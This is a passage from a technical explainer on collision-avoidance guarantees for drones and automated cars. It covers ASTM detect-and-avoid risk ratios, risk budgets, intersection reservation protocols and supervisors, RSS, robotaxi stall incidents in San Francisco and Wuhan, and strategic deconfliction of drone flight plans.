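A ratio of 0.66 means that the system prevents only about one event in three, but even that can be hard for a slow drone with a narrow sensor. *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* (Ellis and Borshchova, 2023) points out that aircraft can approach a hovering drone equally from any direction. Even a sensor with unlimited range would need to cover 324 of the 360 degrees to reach 0.1. By the same reasoning, a forward camera with a 60-degree view can't do better than 0.83 on a hovering drone, so it misses even the ARC-b target unless something else helps, such as the other pilot seeing the drone.

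### The thresholds in ASTM F3442

The standards body ASTM publishes F3442, a performance standard for detect-and-avoid systems on smaller drones. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023) defines an NMAC as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Its limits apply per encounter with a crewed aircraft:

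| Event | Other aircraft transmits ADS-B | Other aircraft does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NMAC | Risk ratio at most 0.18 | At most 0.30 |
| Loss of well clear (within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically) | At most 0.40 | At most 0.50 |

The drone has to act early to meet the limit in the second row. If a system only just met that limit for an aircraft with ADS-B, 40% of the losses of well clear that would happen without the system would still occur. Late manoeuvres would then have to cut the remaining NMAC risk to 45% of what it would be without them (0.18/0.40) to reach 0.18 overall.

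These ratios exclude equipment failures, while JARUS's cover the total system, so 0.30 in one document and 0.33 in the other are not comparable. ASTM limits failures separately, requiring that the system fail less than once per 100 flight hours in low-risk airspace and less than once per 1,000 in medium-risk airspace. Longer failures raise the total ratio more. If the system fails once per 100 hours and each failure goes unnoticed for ten hours, it is unavailable a tenth of the time, and a ratio of 0.18 rises to 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.26.

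ASTM replaced this edition in 2025, so a designer should take the values from the current text. The new *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) also defines a measure for collisions between drones but leaves the thresholds to later work. The ratios may change, because ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25*, begun in July 2025, includes a review of them. ASTM will consider, among other evidence, ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation*, a set of FAA-sponsored flight tests of how well human pilots see other aircraft.

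### Cars and the human benchmark

Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers by their crashes per mile. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Per million miles, they had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, against a human benchmark of 0.21, and 0.67 crashes with any injury, against 3.77. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are the most relevant to conflict resolution, and Waymo's cars had 15 of these, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark.

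Waymo acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The human figures come from police reports, and only the any-injury benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive. These uncertainties are unlikely to account for the gap between 15 and 404.

The comparison includes only crashes in which the Waymo hit something or was hit, which is a more serious limitation for anyone specifying a coordination rule. If a stalled robotaxi makes two other cars swerve into each other, the crash does not count. A target for a coordination system should include crashes the system causes between other vehicles, even though they are harder to find in the data.

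### A worked risk budget

A risk ratio says how much a system helps, but the number of collisions also depends on how often conflicts arise. A risk budget combines the two. For three layers,

collisions per flight hour = λ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × c,

where λ is the number of conflicts per flight hour that would become an NMAC if nobody acted, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that strategic deconfliction, tactical deconfliction and collision avoidance fail, and c is the chance that an NMAC turns out to be a collision.

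Suppose several delivery companies adopt a target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour between their drones, and define an NMAC as two drones at the same height passing within 25 metres. They expect one conflict per 100 flight hours. Each of the three layers fails one time in ten, and one NMAC in 100 is a collision. The expected collision rate is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which meets the target with no margin.

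The companies could divide the work differently. Failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.25 and 0.2 also multiply to one in 1,000, and would suit a fleet with good planning software and cheap sensors. But that fleet would be poorly protected against vehicles that don't share their plans. Even with the original three layers, if one conflict in ten involves a hobbyist's drone that never filed a plan, the total rises to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, because strategic deconfliction always fails in those conflicts (p₁ = 1). The budget therefore needs to count conflicts with non-participants separately.

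Two mistakes make a budget look better than it is. One is to measure p₂ on ordinary conflicts. The tactical layer handles only the conflicts that planning missed, such as those caused by strong wind, and these may be harder to resolve than average. The other is to count the same protection twice. ASTM's NMAC ratio covers everything the detect-and-avoid system does between the start of an encounter and an NMAC, so a designer who uses it for p₂ should not also multiply by a separate figure for the same system's last-second manoeuvres.

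### What a shared fault does to the budget

Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that in one conflict in 100 a single fault disables all three, perhaps because they all rely on the same satellite positioning. In the other 99 they fail independently, as before. The probability that all three fail is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.011,

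or about 11 in 1,000 instead of one. The companies' collision rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, 11 times the target.

| Each layer's own failures | Shared fault | All three fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | Never | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 11 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |

As the third row shows, making every layer ten times better barely improves overall safety. The money is better spent on giving one layer a sensor or data link that the other layers don't use.

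Testing each layer separately probably won't reveal the shared fault, because it raises each layer's failure rate only from 10% to 10.9% of conflicts, a difference that a few hundred tests can't detect. An assessor has to look for what the layers have in common and test them together. JARUS adds that even independent systems can interfere with each other when they respond to the same event, so the combined failure rate can be higher than the product of the individual rates.

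### Growth in traffic

The conflict rate λ rises with traffic. Suppose N drones fly at one height in random directions over an area A. Relative to the others, each drone moves at speed v, and it has a conflict with any drone within distance d of its path. In an hour it sweeps a strip of area 2dv, which contains on average

λ = 2dv(N − 1)/A

other drones. Each conflict involves two drones, so the whole fleet has Nλ/2 conflicts per hour, which is dvN(N − 1)/A. For large N this grows with the square of the number of drones.

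With d = 25 metres, v = 72 km/h and a region 60 kilometres square, 11 drones give the companies' figure of 0.01 conflicts per flight hour. With 21 drones, the rate is 0.02. Even if the layers work as well as before, the collision rate doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and the fleet misses a target it used to meet. Conflicts across the region rise almost fourfold, from 0.055 to 0.21 an hour.

Real drones converge on shops and depots instead of flying at random, which raises the rate. Separate heights or one-way routes lower it. Agencies that monitor high-altitude airspace measure crowding directly. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency uses "occupancy", the average number of other aircraft close to each aircraft, and in its model the technical risk of collision is proportional to occupancy.

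A specification should therefore state the traffic density at which its target holds and require a new assessment before traffic exceeds that density. ASTM's 2025 edition, for example, assumes that a drone meets smaller crewed aircraft no more than once in four days on average. The public may also care more about the total number of collisions than the rate per flight hour. At 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour, a million flight hours a year would lead to an average of one collision every ten years, while 20 million would lead to two every year.

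### How much operation proves a target

Suppose a system has run for n hours without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per hour, and failures are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

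Under the statistical rule of three, a fleet must operate for 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a failure to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour by operation alone. Eleven drones flying continuously would take about 310 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes, so hours flown with old software or in thinner traffic may not count.

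The same limit applies to road data. Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. The upper bound is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the local human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone can't yet show that the cars have a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without such a crash give a bound of 0.045, well below the local benchmark of 0.15.

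A risk budget makes evidence easier to collect because conflicts and failures of single layers are far more frequent than collisions. Thirty conflicts without a failure are enough to show that one layer fails less than one time in ten. But to show that a single fault disables all three layers in fewer than one conflict in 10,000, the companies need 30,000 conflicts without such a fault, which takes three million flight hours at one conflict per 100 hours. Developers can create conflicts faster in simulation, but a simulator includes only the shared faults that someone thought to put in it.

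## Giving road vehicles their turn at an intersection

On roads, the most direct way to meet these guarantees is to make each car reserve its passage before it arrives. Dresner and Stone (2008) designed a protocol for this in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, and some later designs still use its messages. A computer at the intersection, called the intersection manager, grants each car a reservation, the exclusive right to a stated space during a stated time, and no car may enter without one.

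### Booking a passage

The manager divides the intersection into a square grid of tiles, 24 by 24 in the main experiments, and records which car holds each tile at each moment. A car gets across in five steps:

1. Request: the car estimates when and how fast it will reach the intersection. It sends these figures with its size, its acceleration and braking limits, and the direction it wants to take.
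2. Simulation: the manager moves a virtual copy of the car across the grid in small time steps and notes which tiles it covers at each step, plus a margin. It first tries a crossing at full acceleration. If another car already holds one of those tiles at that time, it tries a crossing at constant speed.
3. Grant or refusal: if either crossing is free of conflicts, the manager reserves the tiles and sends the car a start time, an exit lane and the accelerations it must follow. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again.
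4. Crossing: the car keeps to the schedule. If it finds on the way that it can't arrive on time, it cancels and makes a new request.
5. Release: once across, the car reports that it is done, and the manager deletes the reservation.

A lost message delays a car but cannot cause a collision, because a car must stay out of the intersection until it receives a confirmation. After refusing a request, the manager ignores further requests from that car for half the time left until its arrival, up to half a second. A car standing at the line can therefore ask again at once, while a car four seconds away has to wait half a second. This limits the number of simulations and favours the closest cars.

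The first versions kept cars apart but did not always let them through. In the prototype, cars had to cross at constant speed, so a car that had slowed down while waiting for a slot crossed slowly, held its tiles for longer and slowed the next car even more. When the whole intersection was a single tile, heavy traffic eventually came to a standstill. Dresner and Stone fixed this by letting cars accelerate as they cross, and by refusing constant-speed crossings to cars that would arrive at less than 10 m/s.

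The other fault was that a car near the back of a queue could book tiles that the car at the front needed, even though it couldn't pass the front car to use them. The manager now estimates each car's distance from the intersection using the car's own request, as v(tₐ − t), where v is the stated arrival speed, tₐ the arrival time and t the present time. After refusing a car, it rejects requests from farther back in the same lane until a nearer car's request succeeds. A car stopped at the line has an estimated distance of zero, so no car behind it can book first.

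This fix works only within a lane. Dresner and Stone call their policy first come, first served, but Zhong and colleagues point out that such systems don't strictly keep the order of requests. For example, cars A, B and C might ask in that order. If B conflicts with A but C conflicts with neither, C crosses before B. A refused car keeps no place in the queue, and nothing in the protocol limits how many cars from other lanes can cross before it. To meet a specification that sets a fairness bound, the protocol needs an extra rule, such as holding a slot open for any car that has waited too long.

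### How long one car needs the space

Suppose a car 5 metres long crosses a 12-metre zone at a steady 15 m/s. It occupies the zone from the moment its front bumper enters until its rear bumper leaves, so it travels 17 metres, which takes 17/15 = 1.13 seconds.

The manager has to reserve more than that. If the car may be 1 metre ahead of or behind its reported position, the distance grows to 19 metres and the time to 1.27 seconds. If the car's clock may also differ from the manager's by 0.1 seconds in either direction, the reservation has to start 0.1 seconds earlier and end 0.1 seconds later, which brings it to 1.47 seconds.

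If each car needs the zone for 1.13 seconds, about 3,180 cars an hour could use it one after another. At 1.47 seconds, the limit is about 2,450, so these two small errors reduce capacity by 23%. Speed has a larger effect than the errors, because at 5 m/s the same car needs the zone for 4 seconds. This is why the prototype locked up once cars began to slow down.

Dresner and Stone recommend a safety margin measured in time, which grows with speed and extends only along the direction of travel, plus a small fixed margin for sideways errors. A large fixed margin would make cars in neighbouring lanes block each other needlessly. With two lanes in each direction, a 3 by 3 grid of tiles caused more delay than a 2 by 2 grid, because cars travelling in opposite directions both needed the middle row.

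The tiles at the edge of the grid need a longer margin between cars, because a car driving straight across may leave at full speed just behind one that has turned slowly into the same lane, and be unable to stop in time. The manager therefore enforces a full following interval on the edge tiles. It allows shorter gaps on the inner tiles, because the system is fast only if cars can pass close to one another there.

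In simulations with three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 25 m/s, the average delay reached only 0.35 seconds in the heaviest traffic tested. A stop sign run by the same software added about 3 seconds of delay even in light traffic. The simulations left out skidding, and such simplification is a common weakness in this research. Of the 46 studies that Khayatian and colleagues classify by how they model vehicles, 37 treat a car as a point that speeds up or slows down along a line, without steering, slope or air resistance.

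### Choosing a better order

Zhong and colleagues survey four ways to divide an intersection, one of which is to use tiles. The simplest systems reserve the whole intersection for one car at a time. Others reserve only the points where paths cross. The least restrictive systems check the cars' paths against each other directly and can send cars through oncoming lanes if that causes no collision, but this takes a lot of computation.

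The order of entry is a separate choice. The most common rule is first come, first served, which clearly outperformed traffic lights in light, medium and heavy traffic in one comparison in the survey. However, it gives every approach equal weight, so one car from a side street can break up a group of cars on the main road. The second most common kind of policy computes the order that minimises total delay or a similar measure. Other managers serve the longest queue first or hold an auction. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a paper on deadlock at intersections, describes protocols in which all cars cross without stopping, in a fixed pattern worked out for each intersection. Another design in its review lets cars negotiate by radio and counts waiting time towards priority, which should help a car that others keep overtaking.

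When an ambulance or other emergency vehicle is approaching, Dresner and Stone's manager grants reservations only to vehicles in the emergency vehicle's lane. The simpler policy of refusing all other cars would make those ahead of the emergency vehicle stop and block it. When one car in a thousand was an emergency vehicle, emergency vehicles had shorter average delays than other traffic at every traffic level tested.

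The protocol also allows the manager to use a learned policy. The manager's decision process is hidden from the cars, so a designer can change the policy without changing the cars. Dresner and Stone suggest that a car could report its delay when it finishes crossing, which would give the manager a kind of reward. If a learned policy only chose the order of requests, and the tile check still rejected every conflict, a bad policy could cause delays, and even leave cars on a side street waiting indefinitely, but it could not cause collisions between cars that keep to their reservations.

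### When a car breaks down in the middle

Reservations are efficient because they let cars pass close to one another, but this also makes a breakdown dangerous. Cars inside the intersection do not react to nearby traffic, because a planned near miss looks just like an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone simulated one car stopping suddenly while the manager kept operating as usual. With six lanes in each direction, more than 70 cars crashed before the pile-up began to slow, and cars were still colliding a minute after the first one stopped.

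The manager kept admitting cars because it treats tiles as free once a reservation expires, without checking that they are empty. The "done" message could confirm this, but it is optional in the protocol, so a missing message doesn't show whether the tiles are still occupied.

In the full version of the protocol, the manager stops granting reservations as soon as it learns of a crash and repeatedly broadcasts an emergency message. Cars that can stop before the intersection do so, and cars already inside start reacting to their own sensors again. This reduces the average crash from dozens of cars to one or two. That result assumes the crashed car reports the collision immediately. Detection by roadside cameras would probably take longer, and more cars would enter before the manager learned of the crash.

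Dresner and Stone first planned to make every car brake on receiving the message, but found that this made things worse. A car that would have cleared the intersection stopped inside it and became another obstacle.

### Overriding a driver only when necessary

A reservation manager controls every crossing, whereas Alessandro Colombo and Domitilla Del Vecchio used a supervisor that leaves drivers alone as long as a safe way through remains. Early supervisors of this kind treated the whole intersection as one conflict area, according to *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (2015). In *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2016), Ahn and Del Vecchio extended the method to several conflict areas and to more realistic models of how cars move.

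At each time step, the supervisor predicts where the cars will be if the drivers keep doing what they are doing. It then checks whether all the cars could still cross from there without a collision. If they could, it leaves the drivers in control and stores the safe plan it found. If they couldn't, it overrides the drivers with the plan stored at the previous step. Ahn and Del Vecchio prove that the method is recursively feasible, so a stored plan is always available if one existed at the start.

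Suppose two cars are approaching a zone that each will occupy for 1.13 seconds. Car A can enter between 2.0 and 3.0 seconds from now, depending on how hard it accelerates or brakes, and car B between 2.5 and 3.4 seconds. If A enters at 2.0, it leaves at 3.13, before B's latest possible entry at 3.4. Now A's driver starts to brake, and the supervisor predicts that A's earliest entry will slip to 2.3 seconds. A would then leave at 3.43, too late for B. If B went first, it would leave at 3.63 at the earliest, after A's latest possible entry at 3.0. Neither order would then work, so the supervisor stops A's driver from braking, though drivers might find this alarming.

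This check is equivalent to job-shop scheduling, a standard problem from factory planning. The cars are jobs and the conflict areas are machines, each of which can handle one job at a time. For car j at area i, let Tᵢⱼ be the scheduled entry time and Dᵢⱼ the latest possible entry time. The scheduler looks for entry times that minimise the worst lateness:

s* = min over schedules of max(Tᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ, 0), taken over all cars and areas.

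A schedule may not have a car enter a conflict area before the car can reach it, or put two cars in the same area at once. A safe set of accelerator and brake commands exists exactly when s* = 0. This equivalence depends on two facts about cars on fixed paths: more acceleration never makes a car arrive later, and small changes in the commands make small changes in arrival time. A car can therefore arrive at any time between its earliest and latest. This lets the supervisor search for a few entry times instead of searching through every possible sequence of commands. For ten cars over 50 time steps, searching for the commands directly involves at least 500 unknowns, while a schedule for one conflict area involves ten.

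The order is still hard to find. Ten cars can go through a single area in about 3.6 million orders, although a good solver rules out most of them without checking each one. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (2016) credits Colombo and Del Vecchio with showing that the scheduling problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem), and one that did would make every problem in the large class called NP solvable in polynomial time too. The result concerns the hardest cases as the number of cars grows, so a computer may still be able to solve a typical intersection in time.

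Ahn and Del Vecchio simplify the problem with two approximations, each a mixed-integer linear programme, which commercial software solves well. The optimistic version lets cars change speed instantly. If even these cars have no safe schedule, real cars have none. The cautious version allows only some of the commands a real car could use, so real cars can follow any schedule it finds. The supervisor intervenes when the cautious version finds no schedule. It therefore never fails to intervene when there is a danger within its model, but it sometimes overrides drivers when a safe schedule still exists. Ahn and Del Vecchio calculate how large each approximation's error can be. In their simulations, the method ran in real time on a layout designed to cover 20 of the top crash locations in Massachusetts.

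The model includes only one car per lane, so rear-end collisions need separate treatment. It also gives every car a minimum speed above zero, so no car can stop and wait. Until a real car passes its last permission point, it can stop and wait, so it has no latest entry time.

### Human drivers and pedestrians

A supervisor cannot override a car that has no radio, so it has to plan around the times when that car might be in the way. Suppose a human driver is 45 metres from the 12-metre zone and will keep to a speed between 10 and 15 m/s. The car could enter the zone as early as 3 seconds from now and leave it as late as 6.2 seconds from now. The supervisor must keep the zone free for those 3.2 seconds, almost three times as long as the car would need at 15 m/s. *Robust Supervisors* uses an approximate scheduler for such traffic, with a proven limit on its error.

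Dresner and Stone use ordinary traffic lights for human drivers. The manager blocks every tile that a car with a green or yellow light could use, whether or not a human driver is there. Automated cars facing a red light can book any remaining tiles. Human drivers would wait forever if the lights never turned green, although the automated cars would be no worse off.

When people drove half the cars and the lights worked much as they do today, human drivers waited no longer than at a normal traffic light, and automated cars waited only slightly less. Delays fell sharply only when people drove 5% of the cars or fewer. The lights could then turn green for one lane at a time, which left more tiles free, but human drivers waited far longer than everyone else. In light traffic, they waited longer than at a normal traffic light. A city that adopts this system has to decide whether these waits are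 acceptable, even though the average delay will be very low.

Pedestrians and cyclists get push-button signals that give them enough time to cross. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 10 seconds to cross 12 metres, nearly seven times as long as the car's reservation. At an intersection with many pedestrians, the crossing signals may therefore limit capacity more than scheduling cars does.

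### Rules for cars that send no messages

Most traffic today has no intersection manager. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, works without one. Its safe following distance is the rear car's longest likely stopping distance minus the front car's shortest. Suppose a car driving straight across at 15 m/s comes up behind one that has just turned into its lane at 5 m/s. With the same response time and braking values as before, the rear car may travel 7.75 metres before it brakes and 32 metres while braking. The front car could stop in 1.6 metres, so the safe gap is 38.2 metres. A one-second interval behind a car at 5 m/s is only 5 metres. A reservation manager for cars that obey RSS would therefore need much longer margins on its edge tiles, or lower exit speeds.

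RSS treats right of way at a crossing as something other drivers give and no driver may take. A car without priority must be able to stop before the shared space. At 15 m/s, it must begin its response 39.8 metres away. That is about 4 metres before the last permission point, because RSS allows for the car speeding up during its response time. A car with priority may go, but if someone fails to yield, it must brake if it can do so without causing another collision. The same rule applies when its light is green and another car is stuck in the intersection.

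One objection to RSS is that it determines who is to blame without showing that a car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car can follow every rule and still be hit, but reply that the rules would prevent collisions if all drivers followed them. This is logically sound, but it doesn't account for how often other drivers break the rules, so a regulator still needs crash rates.

The formula also depends on accurate inputs. If a wet road halves the rear car's braking to 2 m/s², the gap in the example should be 70 metres, and a car that hasn't detected the water will keep little more than half of that. To guard against perception errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose several independent sensing systems, so that a dangerous mistake occurs only if more than one fails. However, heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar together, so their failures are not fully independent.

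RSS does not guarantee progress either, since two cars can both comply with it while each waits for the other to give way. Its defenders can fairly argue that it was meant only to limit a planner's choices, and that the planner has to decide who goes. In the Austin standoff, the robotaxis' planners didn't decide who would go, and the progress guarantee failed.

### What happened on real streets

In the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, late replies to requests for human confirmation from Waymo's cars broke the deadline and progress guarantees, but only after several hours. Waymo (2026) reported the timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. Requests began to back up at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about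 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in a category that the regulator defines as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

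The fallback guarantee also failed for at least some cars. A car that stops in front of an ambulance has not reached a safe state, even if it has hit nothing. According to SFCTA, crews had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

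The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in Fortune (2025), called this a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the software made the cars wait for a person. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which operators reply matters. If car B is in front of car A and an operator replies to A first, A still can't move and may need to send another request. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting these requests are inadequate, and that this makes delays grow faster than the shortage of operators alone would explain.

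Waymo now gets an alert when its cars' requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both measures should shorten the queue of requests in the next power cut, but they don't limit how long a car may stay stopped in a traffic lane if the queue grows anyway.

A larger failure followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads and elevated roads across Wuhan. At least 100 cars reportedly stopped, and police knew of no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) reports that some drivers ran into the stopped cars from behind and that some emergency call buttons did not work. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road.

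Police said the preliminary cause was a system fault. The 凤凰网 column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service. Baidu had not published a detailed explanation when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) appeared in September, so this account remains unconfirmed.

Whatever the cause, the Wuhan stall broke the fallback guarantee, because a car cannot safely stay in a live lane on an elevated road. The rear-end collisions broke separation, and the cars also failed the guarantee about agents that drop out. A specification that covers any one car stopping without warning does not cover a hundred cars stopping in the same evening, and on a ring road each stopped car takes up space the others need to get clear.

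San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had restored them by July. In August, people in some outer districts of Wuhan could order the cars again. The column in 凤凰网 describes a draft mandatory national standard that would require a car to control itself safely when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. If the column is right about the cause, such a rule addresses it directly. Deciding what counts as safe control on an elevated road with no hard shoulder will be the difficult part.

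San Francisco had two more stalls in 2026. The first was a jam after the Independence Day fireworks, which ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) places in the Presidio, a large park. It broke the progress guarantee for all the stranded cars, and the fallback guarantee for those that ran out of power, since they could no longer move when the road cleared. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service on 18 November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and held up other traffic. Stopping short of deep water is a sensible fallback for one car, but the cars behind it then need another way out, and the progress guarantee fails if nobody has planned one.

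## Planning drone flights so that they do not conflict

Drone operators try to reserve the whole route before take-off, because a drone in the air can't stop and wait for a reservation as a car can at the edge of an intersection. It can only hover or circle, which uses battery and airspace. Operators around Dallas reserve routes with a procedure from ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548-21. Each operator has a service supplier, which can be its own software or another company's, and the suppliers exchange plans directly, without a central manager.

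### From plan to take-off

A flight goes through seven steps:

1. Describe the flight. The supplier turns the route into an operational intent, a chain of boxes of airspace that each have a start and an end time. The start is the earliest moment the drone could enter the box, and the end is the latest moment it could leave.
2. Find the neighbours. The supplier queries a shared directory, the discovery and synchronization service. The directory holds only a rough location for each plan and the contact details of the supplier that manages it, so it returns every plan that overlaps the new one and some that are merely close.
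3. Compare. The supplier fetches the full plans from the other suppliers. If any two boxes share a point in space and their times overlap, the plans conflict.
4. Apply priority. The regulator sets the priority levels, and an operator must plan around any flight with a higher one. The regulator also decides whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, the plan that came first stands.
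5. Replan if necessary. The later operator can change the time, the route or the height. ASTM leaves the method open. If the operator finds no clear route, the drone stays on the ground.
6. Show that the check was up to date. Every plan has a version number, which changes whenever its supplier edits the plan. The supplier sends the directory its own plan together with the version numbers of all the nearby plans. If one is missing or out of date, the directory refuses the entry, and the supplier has to fetch the changed plan and compare again.
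7. Activate. Once the directory has recorded the plan, its state is "accepted". The operator changes this to "activated" when the flight is about to begin.

Without the sixth step, two operators could both correctly find the airspace above the park empty, then file conflicting plans a second later. With version numbers, the directory records one plan first and refuses the other, because the second supplier hasn't seen the first plan and so can't give its version number.

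The directory does not compare the boxes itself. A supplier can therefore fetch every plan and still file a conflicting one if its overlap test is faulty, so an assessor should check each supplier's overlap test separately.

### Two routes over the park

Suppose the two delivery drones fly at the same height at 20 m/s. Drone A flies east and should reach the crossing point above the park at 14:07:00. Drone B flies north and should reach it 15 seconds later. Each operator reserves a box 400 metres long, centred on the crossing point and extending 50 metres to either side of the route. Each also adds 10 seconds before and after the drone's expected time in the box, to allow for wind and a late departure.

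| | Drone A | Drone B, first plan | Drone B, second plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the crossing point | 14:07:00 | 14:07:15 | 14:07:45 |
| Expects to be in the box | 14:06:50 to 14:07:10 | 14:07:05 to 14:07:25 | 14:07:35 to 14:07:55 |
| Reserves the box | 14:06:40 to 14:07:20 | 14:06:55 to 14:07:35 | 14:07:25 to 14:08:05 |

The boxes share a square of 100 by 100 metres, and the first two reservations overlap for 25 seconds. Drone A's operator filed first, so drone B's operator delays its flight by 30 seconds. Drone B's operator could instead have kept the departure time and flown the drone higher, as long as the height ranges of the two boxes did not touch.

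If both drones had kept to the original times, they would have passed about 212 metres apart. The delay protects them if either runs early or late. Shorter boxes would allow a shorter delay. With boxes 100 metres long, the reservations would overlap for only 10 seconds, so a delay of just over 10 seconds would be enough. But each route would then need more boxes, which take longer to compare, and ASTM limits the total number of corners in a plan.

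The width of a box depends on how accurately the drone can fly. The operator adds up errors in the definition of the path, in the drone's navigation and in how closely it follows the path. Only the supplier that draws the boxes needs these details, because the others can compare boxes without knowing anything about the drones inside them.

### When a drone leaves its box

In conformance monitoring, the supplier compares the drone's position reports with its plan during the flight. A drone is "nonconforming" if it is outside its boxes or has not reported its position for too long. Some operators can use other methods with the regulator's approval, for example when a drone has no radio link while inspecting the inside of a tunnel.

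Suppose a headwind delays drone A by 40 seconds, so that it will reach the park at 14:07:40, and drone B is due there at 14:07:45. Drone A is still on its route, but it becomes nonconforming as soon as it is in a box whose end time has passed. Its supplier then adds new boxes that cover where it is likely to go and notifies drone B's supplier, which can ask for drone A's position. Anyone who plans a new flight must avoid both the old and new boxes.

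Drone B's operator has to decide what to do. It can file a new plan, slow the drone down or make it hover, but ASTM prescribes none of these. The procedure has detected that the drones may come too close, and keeping them apart now depends on the other layers.

Drone A can return to normal if it gets back inside its plan or its supplier files a new plan that has no conflicts. If it stays outside for too long, its state becomes "contingent", and it can no longer return to normal before the flight ends. The supplier then replaces the plan with boxes that cover everywhere the drone may go. If the drone no longer responds, they may have to cover its remaining range. With five minutes of battery at 20 m/s, it could be anywhere within 6 kilometres, so one lost drone could block new flights across a whole suburb.

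Suppliers or operators also have to track, over many flights, how often each operator's drones leave their reserved airspace. Frequent deviations may mean that the operator reserves too little space, overestimates its drones' performance or has poor procedures. The target level of safety depends on this record because a reservation prevents conflicts only if the drone stays inside the reserved airspace.

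### What the standard's safety case covers

ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how often drones deviate from their flight plans and what share of operators take part.

It covers only collisions between participating drones, and only the contribution of planning. It leaves out drones outside the system, conflicts that must be resolved in flight, and places without a persistent data connection. It also leaves out crewed aircraft, except that an authorised body can publish a "constraint", a box that tells drone operators about a restriction or planned activity. If the body draws one around a helicopter's planned flight, drones can plan around the helicopter. The supplier only has to pass this information on, and the operator is responsible for obeying any restriction.

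An operator therefore can't apply the standard's factor of 1,000 to its total collision risk. ASTM states that the analysis is not a full safety case for any particular operator.

### How much planning helps in simulation

Two studies by researchers from Airbus and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tested the effect of planning. The first, *Evaluation of UTM Strategic Deconfliction Through End-to-End Simulation* (Egorov, Evans and colleagues, 2021), simulated nine drones at one height in an area 3 kilometres square. Each flew at 15 m/s to a random destination and back. The planner delayed departures until no boxes overlapped, and the simulator then added errors to the drones' speed and heading. The runs covered about 18 million flight hours.

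The researchers calculated risk ratios from how often two drones were within a given distance of each other, with and without planning. They also sorted the results by conformance rate, the share of the flight that a drone spends inside its boxes:

| Margin on each side of the route | Time margin | Risk ratio, at least 90% conformance | Risk ratio, at least 95% conformance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
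| 50 m | None | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| 50 m | 15 s | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 300 m | None | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 300 m | 15 s | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

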